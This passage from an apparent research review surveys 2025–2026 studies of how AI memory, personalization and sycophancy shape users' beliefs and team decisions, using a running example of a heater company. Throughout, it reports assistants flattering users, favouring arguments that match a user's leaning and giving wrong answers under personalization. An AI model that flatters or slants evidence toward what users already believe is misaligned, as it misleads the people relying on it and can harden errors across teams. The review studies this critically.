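Notes can also correct a model. When the user had been right and the model wrong, Mem0's notes led the model to the right answer in 87% of the moral dilemmas and 38% of the science questions. A purchasing manager who tells the assistant about a rival's cancelled heater may therefore get better forecasts later. The other eight managers won't, because the assistant keeps the note only for the manager who mentioned it.

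Real users state fewer misconceptions than these invented users, so the rates would probably be lower in an office. But truthful memories can cause the problem too. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tested truthful memories from ordinary conversations, and the average rate of sycophantic failures rose from 19.3% without memory to about 37–45% with it.

The way software condenses a conversation history can still affect newer models' answers. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took preferences from real conversations and asked models related questions that had many good answers. They repeated each question ten times per model and counted the answers that differed in substance. GPT-6 Sol averaged 3.67 different answers without memory and 3.54 with the full history, but 2.16 to 2.81 depending on which of five memory methods was used. Across six models, all ten answers were the same in substance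 in about 34% of cases with memory and 6% without it.

This study measured how much the answers to one user could vary, not how answers differed between users. But if the assistant's memory holds different preferences for each manager, we would expect the differences between their answers to be more stable. Without memory, any manager might get a suggestion about landlords on Monday and one about students on Tuesday. With memory, the sales manager may get suggestions about large retailers every time, and the finance manager may get suggestions about cheaper models.

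### Wrong facts and different emphasis

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) defines a personalization-induced hallucination as a wrong answer to a factual question from a model that would have answered correctly without information about the user. The researchers gave three small open models a user's chat history and a factual question that was on a similar topic but could not be answered from the history. With four common methods of personalization, accuracy ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%.

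The researchers also built a detector that flags when the history is distorting an answer and then removes the history's influence inside the model. This raised accuracy to around 80% in most cases, so the models evidently contained the information needed to answer many of the questions they had got wrong.

Such low scores are unlikely in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a user's history would make confusing, and they instructed the models to answer on the basis of that history. Following this instruction would often lead to a wrong answer. Accuracy also fell as the researchers included more of the history, which is a more telling result.

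In a simulation, Sun and colleagues had larger models teach small ones acting as students. Students with personalized teachers scored 10.5% lower on average than those with ordinary teachers. But the researchers told the ordinary teachers to explain each answer in detail to a beginner, and told the personalized ones to be concise and use the chat history. Some of the gap may therefore come from the quality of the teaching.

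Answers can also differ without any of them being false. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o) the opinions of a typical Republican or Democratic voter on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They then asked it eight questions on other subjects. Answers to the Republican-leaning user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic-leaning user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. Saved memories and custom instructions had similar effects. The study is small and qualitative, and answers vary by chance between attempts, so it is better evidence that emphasis shifts than of how much it shifts.

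Jain and colleagues found this kind of shift when a model could infer a user's views well. They had two models explain possible government policies on ten topics, and asked the students how closely each explanation matched their own politics. Adding a student's chat history made no significant difference on average. But where a model had inferred the student's views very accurately, the match was a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than where it could not infer them. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's invented users had stated strong opinions, which made the inference easy. A manager's work chats may also reveal their view of the market more clearly than two weeks of questions revealed the students' politics.

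### The slower route through feedback

Unlike memory, which changes the prompt, feedback from users can change the model itself. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, which makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. If two groups use separate models and each model learns only from its own group's feedback, the models' answers may become more different over time.

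In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (September 2026), Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues trained two copies of each of three models on simulated feedback based on US opinion surveys. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's was the reverse. On 160 survey questions not seen in training, the copies chose different answers 12% of the time for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The team repeated the training five times for each model, and the differences ran in the expected political direction every time.

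In a smaller test with one run per condition, the researchers mixed in feedback from the general population. The copies differed on 31.9% of questions when their feedback was fully separate, 16.9% when half of it came from the common pool, and 3.8% when all of it did.

The experiment produced more drift than a firm should expect, for several reasons. The models were small, with at most 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the pooling test used one with only half a billion. The training was deliberately strong, and with a lighter version the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. Few pairs of departments are as opposed as audiences split 90 to 10, and the researchers chose test questions on which the two parties disagree most. These questions were also matters of opinion, whereas the heater company will eventually find out how many heaters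 it sold. Some of the 12% to 41% may also be random variation, because the main experiment did not compare two copies trained on the same kind of audience.

Assistants can't diverge this way at firms that use Copilot, because the shared base model does not learn from their employees' questions. The risk is more realistic for a company that trains one assistant on the sales team's ratings and another on the finance team's. Pooling the ratings would make the two assistants' answers more similar, but both would then learn any mistaken answers that the combined staff prefer.

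Colleagues can also get different answers from the same model. Törnberg and colleagues also trained single models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so for 3% to 4%. This was an exploratory test with one run per model, but it suggests that training can teach a model to adapt its verdicts, as well as its style, to the user.

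### When adaptation improves the work

The case for adaptation rests on a different use of personal information. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) asked 331 online workers with experience in marketing, design or product work to write a marketing plan for an invented company selling lab-grown meat. Of these, 116 worked with a generic assistant, 114 with a personalized one and 101 with a partly personalized one.

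All participants first took tests of personality, reasoning and creativity, and then answered an AI interviewer's questions about their experience and way of working. The personalized assistant received summaries of the test results and the interview. Its users wrote plans that scored 0.59 points higher on what appears to be a ten-point scale, although they sent fewer messages. An AI model scored the plans, and its ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of 200 human experts. With other AI judges, the advantage fell to about 0.35 points.

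Personalization did not make the plans more varied overall. Kelley and colleagues scored each plan by its distance from the average plan. The mean score was 52.3 with the personalized assistant and 53.7 with the generic one. But among the top third of plans, those written with the personalized assistant were about 20 points more distinctive. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because personalization also affected which plans reached the top third. Plans that the AI wrote alone scored 31.8, so the human contribution mattered more for variety than the kind of assistant did.

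The personalized assistant had information about how its users worked, but not about what they had previously claimed about the market for lab-grown meat, so it had few opinions about the market to repeat back to them. The task also had no correct numerical answer. The heater company could give its assistants similar information, such as each manager's job and experience, without storing that the sales manager expects a boom.

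Kelley and colleagues found that people judged the personalized assistant's answers less critically, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Users also trusted this assistant more. That trust may be well placed when the assistant explains a marketing idea in terms a designer understands, but it becomes a problem if the assistant also changes the facts to suit the designer.

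People may not be able to tell when this happens. About 90% of those with a personalized or partly personalized assistant felt that it was tailored to them, but so did 72% of those with the generic one. So a manager who gets an unusual forecast can't rely on how tailored it feels to judge whether colleagues would have received the same one.

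## Whether agreeable advice drives colleagues' views apart

An assistant that favours whatever its user already thinks won't necessarily make the sales manager surer of a boom and the finance manager surer of a slump. People can allow for the slant in what they read, and even a slanted answer may contain something they hadn't considered.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chat

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, reports an experiment that about 1,500 US adults completed online in March 2026. Each participant made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of thirty. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as a tax bill. Others depended on values or appetite for risk, such as how much money to give to a stranger. In one decision, which resembled the heater company's problem, participants ran a small cola business and chose how many gallons to make before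 they knew the demand.

After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards producing more or producing less. In a third of cases they then made their choice without help. In the rest they first chatted for about three minutes with an assistant that ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Half of these chats used an ordinary assistant designed to resemble ChatGPT, and the other half used a more sycophantic version with an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

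Even the ordinary assistant was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed the arguments for each side of every decision and had another AI model record which ones came up. The ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments in an average chat supported that leaning. For the more sycophantic version, the figures were 59 points and 77%.

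The researchers then measured whether people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together or further apart. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary assistant narrowed this gap by 0.22, about a fifth, with each group moving roughly half of that distance. The more sycophantic version narrowed it by only 0.03, a result consistent with anything from a narrowing of 0.10 to a widening of 0.04. The added sycophancy removed most of the convergence but did not drive people's choices apart.

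The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. One decision, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed marginally significant divergence. The main estimate of convergence is probably a little high, because three of the decisions were yes-or-no choices, where random switching also brings the two groups closer. When the researchers replaced those choices with people's certainty about which option was right, the convergence fell from 0.22 to 0.14.

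Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would make choices diverge, and only 10.0% predicted convergence at least as strong as the experiment found. The survey asked them about sycophancy just before they made these predictions, which may have made them more pessimistic.

### How slanted advice can bring people together

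Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and correct for it. Suppose the sales manager expects demand of 15,000 heaters and the finance manager expects 6,000, while the assistant's evidence points to 10,000. To please them, the assistant tells sales 11,000 and finance 9,000. If both managers know from experience that it shifts its answers about 1,000 toward what the user expects, they can each work back to 10,000. If they then give that figure as much weight as their own, their forecasts become 12,500 and 8,000. The gap halves from 9,000 to 4,500, as it would have with an honest assistant.

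In the paper's model, advice changes the gap by

w(2(b − e) − g),

where w is the weight people give the advice, b is the assistant's actual slant, e is the slant they expect and g is the gap they started with. When b equals e, the slant drops out. An assistant that slants more than its users expect still moves them towards their own leanings, which would explain why the more sycophantic version produced less convergence.

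But under the same formula, people can converge without correcting for the assistant's slant. If the two managers take 11,000 and 9,000 at face value, their forecasts become 13,000 and 7,500, and the gap still shrinks to 5,500. It would widen only if the slant exceeded 4,500 heaters, because the assistant's two answers would then be further apart than the managers' original forecasts. Convergence is therefore weak evidence that users correct for flattery, since they may just be learning from the part of the answer that is based on the same evidence for everyone.

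The chats give some support to this simpler account. People converged more when the assistant raised a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more checkable facts. In tasks with a correct answer, they also converged more when the assistant mentioned a number close to that answer. Longer chats made no detectable difference, so extra time to think is an unlikely explanation. These are correlations, and participants' own messages helped shape what the assistant wrote.

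The main evidence that people correct for flattery comes from frequent users. Participants who used AI at least once a week converged by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret this as a sign that people learn from experience how much flattery to expect. But frequent users also found the chats more useful, so they may just have given the advice more weight.

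The more sycophantic version helps to separate these explanations. People who underestimate an assistant's slant should converge less whichever version they use, but a difference in weight should hardly matter when the slant is strong enough to cancel the effect of the evidence. With the more sycophantic version, frequent and infrequent users both converged by about 0.03. This fits a difference in weight better than a difference in awareness, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle the question.

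### Experiments that found harm

An assistant can mislead people without stating anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. In each of three rounds, participants saw an example, stated their best guess at the rule and rated how likely it was to be right. The first example was 2-4-6, and the AI supplied the later ones. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns little from 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule. But 2-8-14, which fits only the rule, would show that the guess is too narrow.

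Of the people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% discovered the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random sets of even numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's confidence rose by 5 points with the ordinary assistant and fell by 57 with the random sets. The ordinary assistant's results were statistically equivalent to those of an assistant told to confirm people's guesses.

Batista and Griffiths also explain mathematically how this could happen even to a perfectly rational person. Suppose a user picks a guess, choosing likelier guesses more often, and the assistant then produces an example by assuming that the guess is true. The user treats the example as new evidence about the world. Averaged over many users, beliefs are the same after the example as before it, so the population gets no closer to the truth. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess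 and becomes more sure of it.

Agreeable advice could drive colleagues' views apart even if every answer were accurate. A finance manager who believes that cheap electricity increases heater sales might ask for examples and read about three real winters that fit. A sales manager who believes that shop promotions increase sales might read about three other winters. Both would be more certain afterwards, with no false facts to correct.

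The argument requires that users not know the assistant chose the examples to suit them, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann assume that they do know. The number experiment also had no group that worked without AI. People tend to look for confirming examples on their own, as the psychologist Peter Wason found with the original task in 1960, so unaided participants might have done just as badly. The experiment didn't measure whether participants' beliefs moved apart, either. If two people both start with "numbers that go up by two" and the assistant encourages both, they end up with the same wrong belief.

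Flattery can affect how people treat each other in personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged their side to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. Those who got sycophantic replies felt more in the right than those who got non-sycophantic ones, and were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. In an earlier preprint of this work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report, as a possible reason, that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

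In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The effect was about the same in both groups, which suggests that people had not learned to discount flattery from AI in particular.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports similar effects on political attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

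People have trouble correcting for a slant they don't notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and did not notice when sycophancy had led them to rely on the chatbot too much. People may still discount any AI's advice a little, but these results make it doubtful that most of them estimate its slant and correct for it.

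### Which comparison each experiment made

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from their choice of comparison. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a more critical one, so we can't tell from their results whether flattery hardened people's positions, criticism softened them, or both. Rathje and colleagues also compared agreeable chatbots with disagreeable ones. They also had a control group that chatted with an AI about cats and dogs, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of that study, standard models with no instruction to agree or disagree did not change political attitudes.

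Conlon and Schwardmann compared two assistants and found that extra sycophancy left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart. But people in the no-chat group, who had no assistant, were further apart still, or about as far. Without that group, the result would have looked like one more warning about sycophancy. A company choosing between two assistants needs the comparison between them, while one deciding whether to have an assistant at all needs the comparison with the no-chat group.

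The experiments also measured different outcomes, with Conlon and Schwardmann looking mainly at what people chose and the others at discovery, attitudes, intentions and confidence. Conlon and Schwardmann's results on confidence came closer to the warnings. After each choice, people rated how certain they were whether the right answer lay above or below a fixed threshold. The ordinary assistant did not widen the gap in certainty between the two groups, but the more sycophantic one widened it by 0.12 standard deviations. Two managers could therefore make much the same forecasts as before and still each be more convinced that the other was wrong.

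Rathje and colleagues attribute the effect on attitudes to a one-sided presentation of facts, and people's enjoyment of the chats to validation. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the assistant's agreement or flattery did. An assistant that gives one-sided arguments without compliments would probably still keep colleagues' views apart.

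The convergence result does not seem to depend on the assistant being unusually frank. The researchers sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but nearly three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment. Sycophancy has shown no upward trend since 2024.

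Customers might still push developers towards more flattery. Studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred a sycophantic AI to a critical one. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These findings are compatible if people like roughly as much agreement as current assistants already provide.

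### Long use, stored memory and opposed interests

A three-minute chat with someone else's chatbot differs from months of work with one's own assistant. Participants could also earn a small bonus for engaged conversation, so they may have read the opposing arguments more carefully than a busy manager would.

Whether long use drives people apart depends on how the assistant slants its answers. In the heater example, suppose both managers underestimate the slant by 500 heaters, keep asking the same question, and treat every answer as new evidence. Their forecasts will settle at 10,500 and 9,500, much closer together than they began, because the assistant's answers still depend on its evidence.

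The result is different if the assistant's slant shifts with the user's view. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a user suggests an idea, the assistant approves, and the user becomes confident enough to suggest a bolder version, which the assistant approves too. In the model, even a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence can spiral into a false belief. The sales manager might go from 15,000 heaters to 17,000 and then to 20,000 in this way. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend over the ten decisions each person made, but every decision was on a new subject, so their experiment did not test such a spiral.

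Stored memory could make it harder for users to correct for flattery. In the experiment, the opening message normally included the user's leaning, so the user had reason to expect an agreeable answer. A manager who asks a neutral question may not expect a stored note to slant the answer, and so won't correct for it.

However, memory may not always increase the slant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine leading models on advice, moral judgments and debates. Information about the user made the models more emotionally aligned with that user, but its effect on how independently they judged depended on the role they were playing.

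Departments also have interests to defend. The participants in the convergence experiment leaned in different directions, but most had no reason to want the other side to lose. At the heater company, the head of sales may lose commission if the heaters run out, while the head of production is blamed for unsold stock. They may ask the assistant for arguments to use against each other, and a good assistant will supply them.

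The evidence for convergence is weaker in the decisions most like such disputes. In decisions with a moral or social side, such as sharing money or contributing to a common fund, the ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by only 0.07 standard deviations, which could be chance. It narrowed the gap by 0.16 in the other decisions, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant either. The live chats studied by Cheng and colleagues are closer to a workplace quarrel, but they involved only one side of each conflict. If both sides consulted a flattering assistant, each might wait for the other to apologize.

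### Closer together or closer to the truth

Moving closer together is an improvement only if people also move towards a better answer. In the seven decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version reduced errors less, and its effect was less certain, but it made people at least as sure of their answers as the ordinary assistant did.

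All seven answers could be worked out from information that participants had seen. In a forecasting task, for example, they knew a company's past earnings and the exact formula for the next year's earnings. An assistant can help with such a calculation, but a company forecasting next winter's demand for heaters has no exact formula to use.

Suppose the assistant's evidence comes from the year of unusually high sales and points to 14,000 heaters. Even if the sales and finance managers correct perfectly for flattery and give the advice half the weight, their forecasts move from 15,000 and 6,000 to 14,500 and 10,000. The gap between them has halved, as before, but their average has risen from 10,500 to 12,250, further from the eventual demand of 10,000. Judged by convergence, the advice worked, but it added a common error to both forecasts.

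The experiment's five financial decisions, which included splitting savings between a bank account and a stock fund, show a hint of such a shared shift. With the ordinary assistant, people who had leaned towards the higher answer lowered theirs by 0.17 standard deviations, while those who had leaned towards the lower one hardly moved. With the more sycophantic version, the first group lowered their answers by 0.19, even though the assistant mostly argued for their side. Most of these decisions had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether the lower average was an improvement.

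## How private AI advice changes team discussion

Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with an assistant brought people's choices closer together, but the participants in their experiment never met. Team meetings are useful mainly because each person can bring facts that the others lack, so an assistant's effect on a team also depends on what the members tell each other after using it.

### A choice that nobody can get right alone

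Suppose three of the heater company's managers, from purchasing, product design and customer service, have to choose between two suppliers of heating elements, Northfield and Southgate. They have seven equally important facts to consider, each an advantage of one supplier or the other.

| Fact | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| Northfield charges less | All three |
| Northfield delivers within a week | All three |
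| Northfield has supplied the company for ten years | All three |
| Southgate can handle a rush order | All three |
| Southgate takes back unused parts | Purchasing only |
| Southgate's elements use less power | Product design only |
| Southgate's elements rarely break | Customer service only |

Each manager knows of three advantages of Northfield and two of Southgate, so all three arrive preferring Northfield and would vote for it. But Southgate has four advantages in total and is the better choice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a group task in which members can find the best option only by combining facts they hold privately.

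If one manager mentions their private fact, the other two see a tie and the speaker still prefers Northfield. Once a second manager mentions theirs, the third knows all seven facts. So at least two managers must share their private facts before anyone has a reason to argue for Southgate.

### Why groups repeat what everyone knows

Stasser and Titus began this line of research in 1985, when they showed that groups discuss the facts everyone has more than the facts only one person has. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) explain that members are both more likely to bring up a shared fact and more likely to repeat it. They also draw on a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod that covers 25 years of such experiments. Teams typically choose the option that the shared facts favour.

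Chance alone would produce some of this. Suppose each manager has time to mention two of the five facts they know and picks them at random. A private fact then comes up 40% of the time, while a fact that all three know comes up 78% of the time because any of them can mention it. At least two of the private facts come up in only about 35% of meetings.

The problem is worse because people tend to mention facts that support the option they already like, and all three managers start out liking Northfield. If they begin by comparing preferences, they find that they agree and may stop there. Colleagues are also more sceptical of a private fact than a shared one, because they have only one person's word for it and can't confirm it from their own knowledge.

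### Common advice and private advice

Two effects of AI assistants should follow, though both are inferences from this reasoning and not experimental results.

The first concerns advice that everyone receives. Suppose the three managers ask the same assistant about the suppliers, and each gets the same five background facts, which are true and favour neither side. Each manager now knows ten facts but still has time to mention only two. The chance that a given private fact comes up falls from 40% to 20%, and the chance that at least two come up falls from 35% to 10%. Although the managers are better informed, the group is less likely to choose Southgate. Similarly, the forecasters on Estimize put less weight on what they knew privately when they viewed more public information.

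The managers may also give the new facts too much weight. When one manager mentions something from the assistant's answer, the other two will recognize it, and this can feel like independent confirmation even though all three got it from the assistant.

The second effect occurs when the assistant gives advice to only one person. Suppose it tells only the purchasing manager that Northfield is about to raise its prices. The company now has one more useful fact, but the fact helps only if the manager mentions it. With six facts to choose from and time for two, the manager mentions it a third of the time. The manager's other private fact, about unused parts, also becomes a little less likely to come up. The manager may not realize that the new fact is private, because the chat doesn't show what the assistant told everyone else.

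All this assumes discussion time is limited. Crowding out should matter less if the managers exchange written notes before the meeting, or if the discussion lasts all day. An assistant could remove the problem if it can open the repair records and the returns policy and tell everyone what they contain.

Zercher and colleagues tested something close to that last case. They had 81 teams of students in Germany choose a pilot for an airline in face-to-face discussions of up to 30 minutes. Some teams had three people. Others had three people plus a chatbot, based on ChatGPT, that held all the facts spread across the team. A third set had two people and the chatbot, which held only part of the information, including some that the two people didn't have.

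Teams whose chatbot had all the facts chose the right pilot more often than teams without a chatbot. Teams whose chatbot had only some of the facts did no better than teams without one, and they trusted it less. Zercher and colleagues had expected that people might doubt facts they could not confirm, even when the team needed exactly those facts. However, the teams with the partly informed chatbot had only two people. Everyone on the team could also see the chatbot's answers, so the study did not test advice that one person receives in private.

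### Facilitators that know nothing about the decision

An AI can also help a group share facts without contributing any of its own. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five people spent ten minutes in a text chat choosing a city for a sports event. With one point added for each advantage and one subtracted for each drawback, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But each participant had only some of the facts, and those favoured the runner-up.

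Some groups worked without help, some saw a single reminder to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator, either a sixth person or OpenAI's GPT-4o. The facilitators had no information about the cities. Their job was to get everyone to speak and to keep track of pros and cons.

| Help for the group | Everyone added a new fact | The facts mentioned favoured the best city | The group chose the best city |
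|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One reminder | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, but they did not make better choices. The differences in the last two columns could be due to chance. The AI addressed individual members far more often than the human facilitators did, which probably drew out people who would otherwise have contributed nothing.

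Among groups with the AI facilitator, 63% mentioned enough facts to identify the best city, but only 23% chose it. Across all the groups, a point in favour of the runner-up was associated with the final choice almost twice as strongly as a point in favour of the best city. Getting people to share their private facts therefore solves only part of the problem, because they may still weigh those facts in favour of the option they first preferred.

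A newer experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), had a better result. In it, 138 groups of three strangers had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each person saw six ratings per candidate, four of which the others also saw. GPT-5 read the chat after each new message and could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue against an agreement that was forming too quickly. It stayed silent if none of these seemed useful enough. In some groups everyone saw its messages, and in others each member got their own in private. Again, the AI did not know the ratings.

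With the AI, 56.5% of groups agreed unanimously on the best candidate, whether messages were public or private (26 of 46 groups in each case), compared with 32.6% of groups without it. The two formats seem to have worked differently, though the direct comparisons between them were not statistically significant. Groups with public messages brought up an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without the AI. Groups with private messages did not clearly bring up more of these facts, but they repeated shared facts about half as often as groups without the AI.

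Part of the gain may have come from groups agreeing more often. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate, whether or not it was the best one. If half of the groups without AI were unanimous, the odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report imply that a little over 80% of the groups with AI were. The share of unanimous groups that chose the best candidate would then have risen only from 65% to about 70%. This matters to a company that treats a unanimous vote as a sign of a good decision.

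The two experiments differed in the model, the size of the groups and the interventions, so we can't be sure why only one of them improved decisions. The most interesting difference is how the groups began. In the city experiment, all five members started out preferring the same wrong option. In the candidate experiment, each member's facts pointed to a different person, so the group had something to argue about from the start. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that a shared wrong preference would have made their task harder.

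A shared assistant could create that harder situation at work. If it recommends Northfield to all three managers, they begin like the groups choosing a city. If it adapts its recommendation to each manager and they end up with different ones, they begin more like the groups choosing a candidate, and their disagreement may bring out the private facts. Different views before a meeting could therefore be less harmful than they look, as long as the managers then compare their reasons. This is again an inference, since neither AI made recommendations of its own.

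Participants still liked the private messages less, rating the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions about its usefulness. One person who received private messages complained that the AI "had different responses for every group member". These participants at least knew that the responses differed, whereas managers who consult their own assistants before a meeting may not.

### Borrowed words and crowded conversations

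An assistant can still influence a user's conversations after the user has closed it. In the first of two experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026), 97 people answered customer complaints using ChatGPT, which the researchers had set to write either warmly or formally. An interviewer who did not know which version each person had used then asked them how a team should handle complaints.

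People repeated words from the version of ChatGPT they had used. On average, an utterance contained 3.00 words that the speaker's own ChatGPT had used, and 2.79 words that ChatGPT had used with someone who had the other version. The second figure is a baseline, since anyone discussing complaints would use some of the same words. The difference is small, about one extra word in every five utterances.

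In the second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people solved a puzzle by video call while a voice assistant played recorded hints at fixed times. After the assistant named one of the puzzle's main elements, teams used its term in a larger share of their references to that element. The share rose by 6 percentage points, and by 15 points when the assistant was helpful and had a human-sounding voice. Most participants did not consider the assistant part of the team, and they generally did not trust it.

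Distrust partly protected the teams. When the hints were useless or misleading, teams did not clearly adopt the assistant's terms for the main elements of the puzzle, but they did adopt its terms for minor ones. Riedl and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence is mostly unconscious, since people resisted it only where they were paying attention.

For a hidden profile, the effect on topics probably matters more than the effect on words. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, even after the researchers allowed for how often the teams discussed it at other times. If the same happens after private use, three managers whose assistants all mentioned delivery times will spend more of the meeting on them and less on whether the heating elements break. Their common vocabulary could also make them seem to agree more than they do. Neither experiment measured that,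 and both observed people within minutes of hearing from the AI.

An AI that joins a discussion as a teammate can take up space in it more directly. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a study that Nia Nixon and six co-authors released in July 2026, compared 16 groups of two students and an AI with 17 groups of three students. Each group discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text for 18 minutes. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) describes the design and main results. The AI, a small Google model playing a character called Clever Lamarr, contributed the most text but the least new information. Students in its groups responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and status. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

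Graffius points out that the groups with AI also had one fewer person. A student with one human partner has fewer human messages to respond to than a student with two, even if the AI has no effect. A comparison with pairs of students, or with three students plus an AI, would separate the effect of the AI from that of group size. The study also lacked a strong measure of decision quality, so the AI may have made the discussion less pleasant without making the decision worse.

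*Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) used the same kind of comparison and found that groups with an AI took turns about as evenly as all-human groups, but their word counts per member were more uneven. People were slightly more likely to build on each other's contributions than on the AI's, though this difference was not significant.

But a wordy AI doesn't always make people say less. The facilitator in the city experiment sent about seven messages averaging 79 words, and the human members still wrote as many messages as members of other groups. The facilitator asked them for facts, whereas Clever Lamarr joined in as an equal and gave its own opinions.

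### Knowing whom to ask

Team members don't all need to know everything, provided they know who knows what. Researchers call this a transactive memory system. According to Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, the idea was first used to explain how romantic couples share the work of remembering. Human teams with such a system have a clear advantage, but Rubin considers it an open question whether teams of people and AI can develop one.

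It gives the team a way to solve the hidden profile. If the purchasing manager knows that customer service keeps the repair records, they can ask customer service whether Southgate's elements break. The chance that this fact comes up then rises from 40% to near certainty, and nobody has to go through everything they know.

People learn what their colleagues know partly by asking them questions. If the purchasing manager asks an assistant instead, they may get a reasonable general answer about the reliability of heating elements. But they don't find out that a colleague has the company's own figures, or let that colleague know that purchasing needs them. An engineer who can get the commercial view from an assistant, as in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, has less reason to look for the person who knows it first-hand. These losses would be hard to notice because people still get answers to their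 questions.

A computer simulation shows how they might build up. Edward Anderson of the University of Texas at Austin, Patrick Figge and Kyle Lewis modelled how individual, team and AI knowledge affect each other over five years. They based the model on earlier work with software engineering teams, but the simulation involved no real teams. The McCombs School of Business' *AI: Not Always a Team Player* describes the results for a typical set of assumptions.

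At first, AI increased both individual and collective learning, and the simulated teams' productivity rose to 12.5 times its starting level. But the AI also helped people concentrate on their own jobs, and they became so specialized that they talked less about the joint task. After five weeks, teams were forgetting shared knowledge faster than they were building it. Productivity began to fall after six months, and three years later it was only three times its starting level. Individual learning slowed too, because it depends in part on the team's shared knowledge.

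The figures mean little for a particular company, because the simulation assumes that people who specialize with the help of AI communicate less. Teams that hold regular meetings, or whose assistant refers them to the right colleague, may not fit that assumption. Even after the decline, the simulated teams were far more productive than at the start. The delay before the decline is a more useful result, because a company that judged the assistant after three months would have seen only the rise in productivity, although shared knowledge had already begun to erode.

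### When colleagues have reasons to exaggerate

The managers described so far want the same thing but fail to say what they know. Managers may also have reasons to misreport what they know. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) analyses this case in a mathematical model with two workers and an assistant that has information about the whole project. The assistant first announces some or all of that information. Each worker then sends a report, the assistant passes both reports on unchanged, and each worker decides what to do.

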